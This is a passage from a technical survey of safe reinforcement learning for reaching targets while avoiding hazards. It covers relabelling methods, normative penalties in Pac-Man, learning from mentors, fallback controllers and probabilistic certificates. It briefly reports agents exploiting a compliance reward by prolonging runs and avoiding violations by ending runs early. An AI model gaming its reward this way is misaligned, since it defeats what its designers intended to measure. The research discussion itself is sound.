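Hoshino and Nakahira (2026), in *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, train a policy while estimating its probability of arrival. They include the remaining time in the state, so a single reward on arrival is enough to define the highest probability of arriving before a deadline. They also use the system's equations of motion to derive a differential equation that the probability must satisfy. Training on this equation can make the estimate more accurate, but training on it alone can fail, because a nearly constant function satisfies it almost everywhere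 and information about the target enters only through its boundary conditions. Their algorithm therefore learns mostly from simulated runs at first and phases in the equation later.

### Turning failed runs into successes

Hindsight relabelling treats a run that misses its target as a successful demonstration of reaching wherever it ended. If a drone tries to reach a landing pad but drifts onto a neighbouring roof, its flight record can be used as an example of how to reach that roof. Li and Zitnik (2025) apply this idea to hazards as well as goals in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*.

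Their method, RADT, starts from recorded runs of an agent that acted at random. For each run it

- sets the goal to the state where the run ended,
- draws random boxes in the environment and notes whether the run stayed out of them, and
- makes a second copy of the run with new boxes that give the opposite result.

A transformer then learns to predict each action from the goal, the boxes, the run so far and the label "avoided" or "entered". When the agent is in use, the operator specifies the real goal and hazards and always sets the label to "avoided". The method needs no reward function, and the operator can change the hazards without retraining.

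Li and Zitnik trained RADT on 2 million random steps of a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach a point without entering a box, though it could physically pass through it. They compared RADT with AM-Lag, the baseline that was best at staying out of the box. They retrained AM-Lag for each box size but trained RADT only on boxes up to 0.16 wide.

| Box width | Time inside box, RADT | Time inside box, AM-Lag | Goal reached, RADT | Goal reached, AM-Lag |
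|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 5% | 1% | 99% | 95% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 26% | 98% | 96% |
| 0.24 | 41% | 46% | 100% | 96% |

At a width of 0.20, RADT spent 36% less time in the box than AM-Lag. But neither method would be acceptable if touching the box destroyed the arm, so these results are more relevant to hazards that an agent should preferably avoid, such as roadworks. In a model of gene activity in developing mouse hearts, RADT trained on 60,000 random steps and reached the desired cell state in every test run. When told to avoid a particular intermediate state, it found another route if there was one, and otherwise spent less time in that state.

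In a random environment, a learner that imitates successful runs can copy risky actions that happened to turn out well. Suppose the toy drone's records come from a policy that chooses hold, creep and drop equally often and lands in about 95.5% of runs. Drop makes up about a third of the choices in the successful runs, because the drone usually lands whatever it does first. A learner that imitates these runs will keep dropping and crash in about 4.5% of flights, even though creeping never crashes.

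Relabelling also can't reveal a place that no run has visited. In the ten-room corridor, a robot moving at random needs 12.2 million steps on average to reach the charging bay, so a record of 2 million steps has only about a 15% chance of containing an arrival. Li and Zitnik avoided harder robotics tasks partly because agents rarely learn to reach distant goals from random data.

### Teaching obligations and prohibitions

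Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, directly compare learning a ban with learning a duty. They use *normative restraining bolts*, which combine a formal rule with a penalty for breaking it. A small automaton follows the run and detects violations, and the network receives the automaton's state as input along with the game's. An earlier version rewarded compliance, but agents could then collect more reward by prolonging the run.

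The 2026 experiments use Pac-Man, in which a character collects food in a maze with two ghosts. After eating a power pellet, the character can eat the ghosts for extra points. One rule forbids it to eat ghosts. Another requires it to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100, which is a reach requirement with a deadline. Neufeld and colleagues trained agents with two standard methods, DQN and PPO, and chose training lengths that gave good results.

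| | Ban on eating ghosts | Duty to eat a ghost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps, DQN | 2.5 million | 20 million |
| Training steps, PPO | 5 million | 10 million |
| Violations per game, DQN | 0.009 | 0.12 |
| Violations per game, PPO | 0.005 | 0.056 |

The duty took two to eight times as many steps to learn, and the agents still broke it more often. This probably has more to do with the timing of the penalties than with the difficulty of finding a ghost, since even agents that had learned only to maximise their score fulfilled the duty in about 30% of games. An agent that eats a forbidden ghost loses points immediately, while an agent that neglects the duty loses nothing until its score reaches 100. By then it has taken many steps and has to work out which were mistakes.

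The delay mattered even more when both rules applied and the duty had priority. With a list of game features as input, PPO ate a ghost in time in 96% of games, while DQN did so in only 59% and won 18% of its games. When the network received screen images instead, it learned each rule separately but could not learn a good policy for both. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delayed penalty.

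Choosing the size of the penalties required far more training. For each set of rules, the search covered 100 combinations of penalties, with five agents trained on each. At 10 million steps per agent, choosing the penalties for the duty alone would have taken about 5 billion steps. The training lengths in the table don't include this search.

### Less exploration, or better use of it?

The distance score of Hsu and colleagues can reduce exploration by encouraging an agent to move towards the target before it has ever reached it, provided the designer knows roughly which way the agent should go. With the same amount of training, RAPCPO reached its targets more often than a version that learned only from arrivals, so it probably needs less exploration for a given reliability. PVF and RADT make better use of data that a policy has already collected. A restraining bolt specifies what the operators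 want the agent to do but doesn't help the agent find a way to do it.

| Method | Reported training | Effect on exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues | 5 million network updates for Lunar Lander | Less, if distance is a good guide |
| Pan and colleagues | At most an hour per task | Less, in the tasks tested |
| Fontanari and colleagues | Two hours of simulated runs for the one-legged robot | None, since it judges a given policy |
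| Li and Zitnik | 2 million random steps for the robot arm | None, but it learns more from each run |
| Neufeld and colleagues | 2.5 to 20 million steps per agent | None, and the search for penalties adds a lot |

Choosing where runs start can also reduce exploration. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for hazard avoidance. The agent practises more often from starting conditions where it has never stayed safe, and from ones it used to handle but now handles badly. It learned to stay safe in over 50% more of the difficult conditions than the best earlier method. If actions always have the same effect, one safe run proves that safety is possible from that start, but an unsafe run may only mean that the policy is still poor.

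When an agent must learn to reach a target, starting some runs near it lets the agent experience arrivals from the beginning of training. Fontanari and colleagues started their one-legged robot anywhere between −10 and 60 metres, with the finish line at 50, so some runs began at the target. This method requires a simulator or someone to carry the robot to its starting position.

These experiments also took place in simulators, where failures during training waste only computing time. In Lunar Lander, the agent began by choosing 95% of its actions at random, which would soon crash a real craft. None of the methods limits harm during training as Mazumdar and colleagues' method does for small environments.

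RADT comes closest to avoiding this problem, since it can learn from old records without acting. But someone has to collect the records, and Li and Zitnik used records from an agent that moved at random through the regions it was later supposed to avoid. They also tested the network after every 100 of its 10,000 training steps and kept the version that performed best. At 60 trial runs per test, choosing the final policy for the robot arm took about 6,000 runs.

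## Can a mentor, a fallback policy or abstention replace exploration?

Suppose a drone has two buttons that nobody has ever pressed. One permanently lands the drone and the other permanently wrecks it, and the drone has only one flight. Nothing it can observe beforehand depends on which button is which, so it can only guess. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In the mirror-image environments described earlier, landings and wrecks could be too rare to observe. Here a single press reveals which button is which, but it also ends the flight.

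A simulator, a reset, a pilot who knows the right button, or a controller that already lands the drone would be enough to solve the problem in one try. A drone with none of these may still have the option of taking no action.

### Why unlimited exploration ends badly

An agent that never stops exploring may still end up doing badly. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are *asymptotically optimal* in every environment with computable probabilities. The expected future reward of such an agent eventually approaches the best still available from its current situation. Even a wrecked drone meets this weak requirement, because nothing it could do would earn more.

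Suppose an agent tries some plan, such as diving at the ground for ten steps, only four times, although it has endless opportunities to try it again. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the fifth attempt and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. The agent never makes a fifth attempt, so it observes and does the same things in both environments. In the second, it passes up the maximum reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying every plan forever. If one plan destroys the agent at least 1% of the time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1%.

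Cohen and colleagues conclude that, for any event, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses every recognisable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. The theorem also implies that a drone that explores forever will either land or permanently lose every recognisable way to reach the pad, but it doesn't determine which.

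The proof assumes that the true environment never lets an agent collect nearly maximal reward forever. An environment where a drone earns the maximum reward for staying on its pad violates this assumption, so in principle the drone could stop exploring after landing. But Cohen and colleagues note that existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything anyway.

An agent that weighs risks using prior beliefs may stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, the first action always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. At the start, trying the second action is worthwhile. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that it will always give 0 is 99%, and another attempt forgoes more reward than the agent can expect to gain. Stopping is sensible for an agent collecting rewards, but if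 the second action were the only way to land, the agent would never land.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues relies on a mentor who, when asked, shows what they would do in the current state. The agent keeps a list of unfamiliar states in which it has asked, together with the mentor's answers. At each step it

- predicts what the mentor would do,
- finds the nearest state on the list in which the mentor did that, and
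- takes the predicted action if that state is close enough, and otherwise asks and copies the mentor.

It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions.

Suppose the mentor approaches the pad from the left in light winds and from the right in strong ones. The drone has recorded the mentor going left in a wind of 3 metres per second and right in a wind of 7, and it treats differences of up to 0.5 as familiar. At 3.3 it predicts "left" and goes left. At 4.6 it asks the mentor, regardless of its prediction, because both recorded winds differ from the current one by more than 0.5. The drone therefore follows a wrong prediction only if the mentor once took the same action in a wind within 0.5 metres per second of the current one.

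This limits the harm if similar states call for similar actions, an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. Let μ(s, a) be the chance that action a causes no irreparable harm in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′, the assumption is

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance from s to s′).

If L is 0.02 per metre per second, using an answer from a wind that differs by 0.3 metres per second adds at most 0.6 percentage points to the risk.

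The agent doesn't need to know L, but it has to measure distances on a scale for which the assumption holds. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped for spots larger than 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot would be close in size to a 3 mm spot but would need a different response. They compare the requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

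### From predicting the mentor to matching the mentor

The proof uses three reductions, steps that each turn a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The proof starts with an agent that predicts the mentor's actions and learns the right answer after every prediction. Existing algorithms make few mistakes on this problem if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of sufficiently simple policies.

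The first reduction lets the algorithm learn from fewer answers. Suppose an algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes in 10,000 predictions when it always learns the answer. If it learns the answer at only 10,000 randomly chosen steps out of a million, it makes, on average, at most about 2,000 mistakes in total over the million steps.

The second reduction adds the test for familiarity, which limits the harm from each mistake. If each of the 2,000 mistakes adds at most one in 100,000 to the risk, the total added risk is at most 2%. The agent uses a stricter test in longer runs, so the total added risk approaches zero as runs get longer.

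The third reduction extends the guarantee from avoiding harm to earning reward without changing the algorithm. The limit on added risk holds for every definition of harm that satisfies local generalization, so "harm" can include reaching different states than the mentor would have. If the added risk of this harm is 2%, and rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the agent earns at most about 20,000 units of reward less than the mentor over a million steps.

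Plaut and colleagues measure this regret against a mentor who starts from the same state and then chooses their own actions. A wrecked drone therefore incurs regret for every later step that the mentor would have spent on the pad. Suppose each step on the pad earns 1 and the mentor always lands within 20 steps. A regret of 20,000 over a million steps then means that the drone has at most about a 2% chance of never landing. The drone can thus learn to land without having to search for the pad, provided the mentor knows how to get there.

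### How often the agent has to ask

Over T steps, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms, where n is the number of dimensions of the state space. The exponent is below 1, so the regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero. With many dimensions, however, this takes extremely long.

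| Dimensions | Exponent | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 6 | 13/14 | 37% | 10²⁸ |

The last row describes a drone with three position and three velocity coordinates. The agent has to ask the mentor about every small region of the state space that it enters. If each region is a tenth as wide as the whole space, there are ten regions in one dimension and a million in six. Plaut and colleagues suggest that records collected beforehand could replace many of the questions. They also describe two earlier algorithms, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy (both 2019), that avoid this dependence on the dimension n by assuming a finite number of states. The regret bounds of those algorithms grow in proportion to the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for a drone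 with a trillion states.

The assumption that the mentor's policy is simple is essential. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that without it, an agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to meet catastrophe in the worst case. Their construction can be applied to a drone that makes a million flights in random winds. The winds are divided into 10,000 equally likely bands, and a coin toss decides for each band whether the left or the right approach is safe. The wrong approach has an average risk of one in 40,000 of wrecking the drone.

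If the drone asks 1,000 times, it still has to guess in at least 9,000 bands. It takes the wrong approach on about 450,000 flights, and its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000, although the mentor never crashes. Local generalization holds here, because a wrong approach is only slightly risky in any one wind, but it doesn't help, because the drone can't use the answer for one band to infer the right approach in another. A mentor who switches sides at a single wind speed would be much easier to learn from, since a few answers would narrow down the switching point and show the right approach in nearly every band.

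### Declining to act

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers agents without a mentor, partly because it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor. In each round, the agent observes its situation and either abstains, for a reward of exactly 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows that the policy works in the most familiar situation, represented by the origin of the state space, and that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance.

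Sometimes this agent has no safe way to explore. Suppose a run has 100 rounds, L is 1 and every situation is 100 units from the origin. Committing might earn 1 each time or lose 99 each time, and the agent can't learn which by abstaining. An agent that always abstains may miss out on 100 in total, while one that commits even once may lose 99. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can make the average regret approach zero if the situations' distance from the origin grows with the length of the run in this way.

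Liaw and Plaut's algorithm always abstains outside a trusted region around the origin. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until it has enough evidence that committing there is harmful. In a run of a million rounds the region has a radius of about 14, so with L = 1 a single trial can lose up to 14. The algorithm allows such losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model has no traps and that any loss becomes tolerable in a long enough run, which isn't true of a wreck. The guarantee is also weak for short runs. Even in one dimension, and ignoring constants, the regret bound exceeds the number of rounds in runs shorter than about 25 million rounds.

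For the hovering drone, abstaining means holding its position. If holding is harmless, this meets a requirement to avoid crashing, but not a requirement to land. A drone that holds in every unfamiliar wind may never land, even though each decision to hold looks reasonable. Waiting is also assumed to forfeit a reward of at most 1 per round, whereas a drone that keeps waiting will eventually drain its battery and fall.

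The fixed-cost exit discussed earlier avoids this problem because it ends at the target. Similarly, a machine that can safely switch itself off anywhere can meet its requirement by abstaining, but only because it already has a known route to a safe state.

### Improving a policy that already arrives

Many machines have a controller that reaches the goal, though slowly or wastefully. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (2024) gives the example of a robot that must reach a safe goal and should avoid areas with high penalties. A simple controller that reaches the goal is easy to design, while an agent that learns from scratch may waste many episodes before it gets there.

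It is difficult to improve such a policy without losing its ability to reach the goal. In *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning*, Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024) point out that switching freely between two policies that both reach the goal can produce a policy that doesn't. For example, a robot halfway between two charging bays can reach one by always going left and the other by always going right, but if it keeps alternating, it will never reach either.

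Their method, CALF, lets the learned policy act when the agent's estimate of its future reward has risen by at least a fixed amount since the last time this condition was met. Otherwise the known policy acts, with occasional random exceptions. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) apply a similar rule to an already trained policy and call the known policy the *fallback*.

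If the estimate starts at −200, can't exceed 0, and must rise by at least 10 each time the learned policy qualifies, the policy can qualify at most 20 times. If the probability of a random exception starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% per step, these exceptions add at most ten steps on average. The learned policy then acts on at most about 30 steps on average, however long the run lasts, and eventually the fallback acts alone. Malaniya and colleagues prove that if the fallback approaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every state, so does the combination.

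Under stronger assumptions, they also limit the time this takes. In the example, there is about a 95% chance that no random exceptions occur after the first 50 steps. If so, the learned policy acts at most 70 times, so the fallback must act for at least 50 steps in a row somewhere in the first 3,550. If 50 such steps are nearly always enough for the fallback to arrive, the agent will probably arrive within 3,550 steps.

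The condition "from every state" can't hold if there are traps. The toy drone's creep action always lands it from a hover but can't land a wreck, so if the learned policy drops the drone even once, the fallback may be too late. Malaniya and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent violations of safety constraints. It is meant to ensure that the agent reaches its goal, whereas most methods that override an agent's actions, such as shields, mainly prevent forbidden behavior.

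The guarantee of eventual arrival may also be of little use in a short run. If the probability of a random exception shrinks by only 0.1% per step, the learned policy can supply over 60% of the actions in a run of 1,000 steps. In experiments on four simulated control tasks, the method could still achieve good performance with a 100% observed arrival rate.

A known fallback policy can also help during training and then be removed. In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) have the agent take most actions from the known policy at first, then gradually hand over to the learned one. The agent therefore reaches the goal often from the beginning, without first having to find it by chance. In their experiments, this method had the highest rates of reaching the goal among the methods compared, both during training and after the known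 policy was removed. They also prove a lower bound on how often the learned policy reaches the goal by itself, although it may do so less often than with the known policy's help.

### Staying close to a safe policy

Another approach limits how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one. In *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025), the new policy may be at most α times as likely as the trusted policy to take any action in any state. If α is 1.1 and the trusted policy turns left 20% of the time, the new one may turn left at most 22% of the time. If the trusted policy fails to meet a requirement with probability at most ε₀ in runs of T steps, then the new policy fails with probability at most

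ε₀ × α^T.

The requirement can include arriving by a deadline, and Cloete and colleagues tested the method on such a reach-avoid requirement. They estimate ε₀ from runs of the trusted policy. For example, if all 10,000 runs succeed, the limit is about 0.07% with 99.9% confidence. The operator then knows the new policy's limit before training it, and the limit also applies during training.

The limit grows exponentially with the length of the run. With ε₀ = 0.07% and α = 1.01, it is about 0.19% for 100 steps, but for 1,000 steps it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, α can be at most about 1.003, which hardly allows the policy to change. The new policy also can't take any action that the trusted one never takes, so it can improve a known route but can't discover one that depends on an untried action.

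### When the mentor is costly, wrong or absent

Help can shift the burden of exploration to someone else. A pilot had to learn to fly, and engineers had to design and test the fallback controller. This earlier work is often acceptable, since the pilot and the controller may already exist and can help many agents. The pilot must also answer questions during training. In the six-dimensional example, the drone asks about 373,000 questions in its first million steps, ignoring constants. At ten seconds each, answering them would take the pilot more than 1,000 hours.

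Help also limits what the agent can achieve. The guarantee in Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper compares the agent with its mentor, who may be far from optimal. An agent that wrecks one drone in twenty, or hovers forever, has no regret if its mentor does the same. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

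Some agents can do better than their mentors. According to the 2025 paper, Kosoy's agent eventually earns the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which asks its mentor when it expects to learn a lot from the answer. Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and its probability of asking approaches zero. Mentee is idealised, however, because it must weigh every computable environment.

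In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), an agent has several mentors and hands control to one of them when its own prospects look bad. Ignoring constants, it does nearly as well as the best mentor on all but about 10,000 of the first million steps. But it can learn from a mentor only by letting that mentor act, so a mentor could make a fatal mistake before the agent learns that the mentor is unsafe.

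Operators could interfere less by letting the agent propose actions and having the mentor veto the dangerous ones. Cohen and colleagues prefer this if the mentor can reliably recognise danger. But they argue that in a complicated environment, a mentor may never carry out some dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and may then fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. In that case it is safer for the mentor to choose the actions.

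The mentor also has to answer in time. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues assumes an immediate reply to every question. If a pilot needs two seconds to answer and the drone makes ten decisions per second, the drone must make 20 decisions by itself. It can hold its position if that is harmless. Otherwise it must already have a return policy or a fallback controller when it asks.

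## How can a policy be shown to reach the safe state?

A fallback controller or learned policy is useful only if it actually reaches the safe state. A PAC guarantee would be enough to show this, but neural networks rarely come with one, and many operators get their policies from someone else. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors who deliver policies as sealed programs, so the buyer can only send in observations and see the resulting actions. Checking a finished policy is simpler than learning one in one respect, because the checker only has to find out what that policy does, not which possible policy is best.

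### Testing against a deadline

If a drone must land within ten steps, every test flight ends in a definite success or failure. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, just under 5%, of completing 299 independent flights without a failure. So 299 flawless flights support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, even if the operator knows nothing about the environment. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the upper limit on the failure rate as about 3/n after n flawless runs. At the same confidence, 20 successes in 20 trials rule out only failure rates above 13.9%.

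Supporting the same 1% limit takes 473 flights if one of them fails, and 628 if two do. The operator has to fix the number of flights beforehand. If the operator extends the test to 473 flights whenever a drone fails once in the first 299, a policy with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing either the original or the extended test, instead of 5%. Such a test isn't *sound* at the 95% level as defined in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), which requires a procedure's intervals to be correct at least as often as its stated confidence. Testing many policies also raises the chance of a false pass. If 20 policies each fail 1% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 299 flights without a failure.

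GS and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. They include both conditions because an agent could otherwise avoid violations by ending its runs early. Their calculation assumes that runs are independent, so they draw a new starting state and new noise for each one. This is easy in a simulator, but *Physical AI* warns that real robot trials may share a set-up or an operator, which can make their results dependent. For example, 299 landings on one calm afternoon are weak evidence about landing in wind. GS and colleagues repeat the test at several levels of sensor and motor noise, and each result applies only to the level tested.

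### Arrival without a deadline

Without a deadline for reaching the safe state, a drone that is still hovering when the test ends has neither succeeded nor failed. If the operator counts the flight as a failure, the end of the test becomes the deadline.

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* uses p_min to end such runs. The algorithm looks for a set of states that the run keeps revisiting. After enough visits to each state, it rules out an exit from the set by the same reasoning as for the sealed rooms, stops the run and records that the drone will never land. A run may settle into several such sets in turn before it reaches the final one, so the algorithm requires more visits for each new set.

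Running the policy many times gives an estimate, with a margin of error, of the probability that it eventually reaches the safe state. But no estimate can establish that this probability is exactly one, so proving almost-sure arrival requires an argument that covers every possible run.

### A number that falls until arrival

The usual argument is a *ranking supermartingale*, which gives each state s a number V(s) of zero or more. Outside the target, this number must fall by at least a fixed amount ε on average at every step:

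V(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) + ε.

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and π(s) is the action that the policy takes in s.

Suppose a hovering drone lands on its pad with probability 0.2 at each step and otherwise keeps hovering. Let the hovering state have value 5 and the landed state value 0. After one step from hovering, the average value is 0.8 × 5 = 4, a drop of 1.

Akshay and colleagues prove that such numbers guarantee arrival. They add ε to the value for every step taken. Until the drone lands, the value itself falls by at least ε per step on average, so the total doesn't grow on average. If a nonnegative total like this starts at 5, the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 5 in 1,000. When ε is 1, a drone still hovering after 1,000 steps has a total of at least 1,000, so the chance of this is at most 0.5%. The chance that it is still hovering after a million steps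 is at most 0.0005%, and the chance that it hovers forever is zero.

The value 5 is still a valid certificate if the landing probability is really 0.19. The average value after one step is then 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, a fall of 0.95. For a landing probability of p, the fall is 5p, so the certificate fails only if p is 0. However, a smaller fall gives a looser bound on the average arrival time, which is at most V(s)/ε. With p = 0.01, the fall is 0.05 and the bound is 5/0.05 = 100 steps.

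A ranking supermartingale can't assign a valid number to a trap, because the number would have to keep falling there forever. A trap in the model therefore rules one out even if the policy never enters the trap. The creeping drone in the toy model lands with probability one but has no ranking supermartingale, because the model includes the wrecked state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) applies its conditions only within a set of states that the policy never leaves, which requires a proof that the policy stays in that set.

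Other certificates allow for some risk of failure. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) uses a version in which the value starts at 1 or less and has to keep falling on average only while it is at most 1/(1 − p). A run can miss the target only if its value climbs above this limit, which happens with probability at most 1 − p. For the drone that drops at once, hovering could have the value 1, the pad 0 and the wreck 11, which is above the limit of 10 for p = 0.9. The average value after the drop is 0.05 × 11 = 0.55, which is less than 1, so these values certify a landing probability of at least 0.9, while the true probability is 0.95.

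If the operator knows the transition probabilities, it is easy to find a certificate for a policy that always arrives. The expected number of steps to the target always works, because it falls by 1 on average with each step. In the first example it is 5. Abate and colleagues prove that a certificate can also be obtained through reinforcement learning. If the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on the target, then 1/(1 − γ) minus its expected discounted reward is a certificate, provided that the policy is certain to arrive and its expected arrival time has a finite limit. With γ = 0.9 and a landing probability of 0.2, this certificate is about 3.6 for the hovering drone and falls by about 0.7 per step on average.

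They tested this and a second choice of rewards on a slippery 20 by 20 grid with eight different requirements. For each requirement, the certificate was valid for a policy that was certain to meet it and invalid for one that wasn't. But they calculated the values exactly from known transition probabilities and left values learned by neural networks to future work.

### Why samples alone are not enough

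Akshay and colleagues prove that, without further knowledge, no algorithm can learn or check a certificate within a number of samples that depends only on the numbers of states and actions and the permitted chance of failure. The hovering drone shows why this is true of checking. The value 5 is correct if the landing probability is one in a trillion but incorrect if it is zero, and, as in the earlier impossibility proofs, any test of fixed length can miss a landing that is rare enough.

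The argument must be slightly different for learning, because the learner could guess a certificate. In the paper's example, the agent may enter a middle state from which it moves to the target with only a tiny probability. Akshay and colleagues argue that the learner can't produce a correct certificate before seeing this transition. But the values 6, 5 and 0 for the three states are correct whenever the probability isn't zero, so a learner could produce them without taking any samples.

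Guessing doesn't work for this pair of environments, so the theorem still holds. A drone shuttles between rooms A and B, and one room has an exit that leads to the pad but rarely opens. If the exit is in A, the drone always moves from B to A, so B must have the higher value. If the exit is in B, A must have the higher value. As with the mirror-image environments, the data don't distinguish the two until the drone finds the exit, so any guess is wrong in at least one of them.

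### Carrying a certificate from a model to reality

If p_min is known, the learner can estimate the transition probabilities, calculate the expected arrival times V in the estimated model, and use them as a certificate for the real environment. Akshay and colleagues work out how accurate the model has to be. Let η be the total error in all the estimated probabilities and B the largest value of V. The errors can change the average next value by at most Bη. In the model V falls by exactly 1 per step, so it also falls in reality if

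η < 1/B.

For the hovering drone, B is 5, so η must be below 0.2. If the model's landing probability is 0.2 and the true one is 0.19, the probabilities of landing and of hovering are each off by 0.01, which makes η 0.02. The guaranteed decrease is 1 − 5 × 0.02 = 0.9, and the actual decrease is 0.95.

The learner can't calculate B until it has a model. Akshay and colleagues therefore also give a stricter threshold based on p_min:

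η < (p_min/2)ᴰ / D.

Here D is the length of the shortest possible route to the target from the state farthest from it. Halving p_min allows for the fact that the model may underestimate a real probability.

This threshold shrinks exponentially with D. The robot that picked doors at random moved through a chain of six rooms with p_min = 1/5. Its longest expected arrival time was 19,530 steps, so η < 1/B requires an error below about 5 in 100,000. The threshold based on p_min is 1.7 in ten million, which is about 300 times stricter. Meeting it takes roughly 90,000 times as many samples, since the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The learner doesn't know D either, and may have to assume it is one less than the number of states. With 100 states and p_min = 0.1, the threshold is then about 10⁻¹³¹.

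Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence on D is necessary. It is not necessary if the learner can sample any state directly. Almost-sure arrival depends only on which transitions are possible, and observing a transition once shows that it is possible. In a finite environment, arrival is therefore almost sure once the observed transitions include a route from every state to the safe state, even if the probability estimates are rough. With 100 states and p_min = 0.1, 73 samples per state are enough to find all these routes with a probability of at least 95%.

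The learner can then assume that each observed step towards the target has probability p_min and that every other outcome leads to the state farthest from the target. The expected arrival times under this pessimistic assumption are a valid certificate for the real environment. But an agent that has to travel may need exponentially many steps just to visit the last room of the chain. If the environment contains a trap, the learner must also show that the policy never enters it, and it can't do this from observed routes.

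### Certificates that held beyond the threshold

Akshay and colleagues tested the threshold η < 1/B in seven environments. For each environment, they calculated V in a model, changed the transition probabilities slightly to create a "real" environment, and checked whether V still fell on average from every state outside the target.

| Environment | Largest value B | Total error η | Guaranteed fall, 1 − Bη | Smallest actual fall |
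|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-state cycle, progress probability 0.01 | 200 | 0.017 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| Four-state cycle, one bottleneck of 0.01 | 82.5 | 0.020 | −0.65 | 0.78 |
| Four-state cycle, progress probability 0.1 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Five states without cycles | 3.1 | 0.010 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 3 by 3 grid | 5.0 | 0.010 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Six-state chain | 15.7 | 0.010 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
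| 100 states, one rare transition | 10,667 | 0.010 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

In three environments the error was above the threshold, so the theorem did not guarantee that the certificate was valid, but it was. The threshold is conservative because it multiplies the total error by the largest value of any state, even if most of the error affects transitions between states with similar values.

An operator can't rely on this. Suppose that in a model, a hovering drone lands with probability 0.01 per step, so that V is 100 and the threshold is 0.01. If the real drone never lands, the total error is 0.02 and the certificate is worthless. The threshold is therefore only twice as strict as necessary here. The operator also can't calculate the last column of the table, because that requires the real transition probabilities.

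Mallik and Žikelić look for one certificate that covers a whole range of possible environments, instead of relying on a single estimate. They treat each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes. In one example, a system starts between 2 and 3 and must reach 90, and an unknown constant between 0.25 and 0.5 pushes it forward at each step. Their program found a certificate for the whole range, proving that the system arrives with probability at least 0.9 if the policy always takes the largest permitted action. The certificate decreases so slowly that it only bounds the average arrival time at several trillion steps, although the system actually takes about 100 to 150. The operator has to know the form of the dynamics and be sure that the true parameter lies within the range.

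### Systems that move continuously

A real drone has infinitely many possible positions and speeds, so no learner can sample them all. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, certify that such a system will stay inside a safe region forever. They look for a core set of states that no possible disturbance can push the system out of, then show that the system reaches this core within K steps without leaving the safe region. This turns the problem of avoiding unsafe states forever into a reach-avoid problem with a deadline of K steps.

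For the second step, they fit a function that must grow by a fixed factor at every step until the system reaches the core. They check this condition for M sampled disturbances, where

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m)

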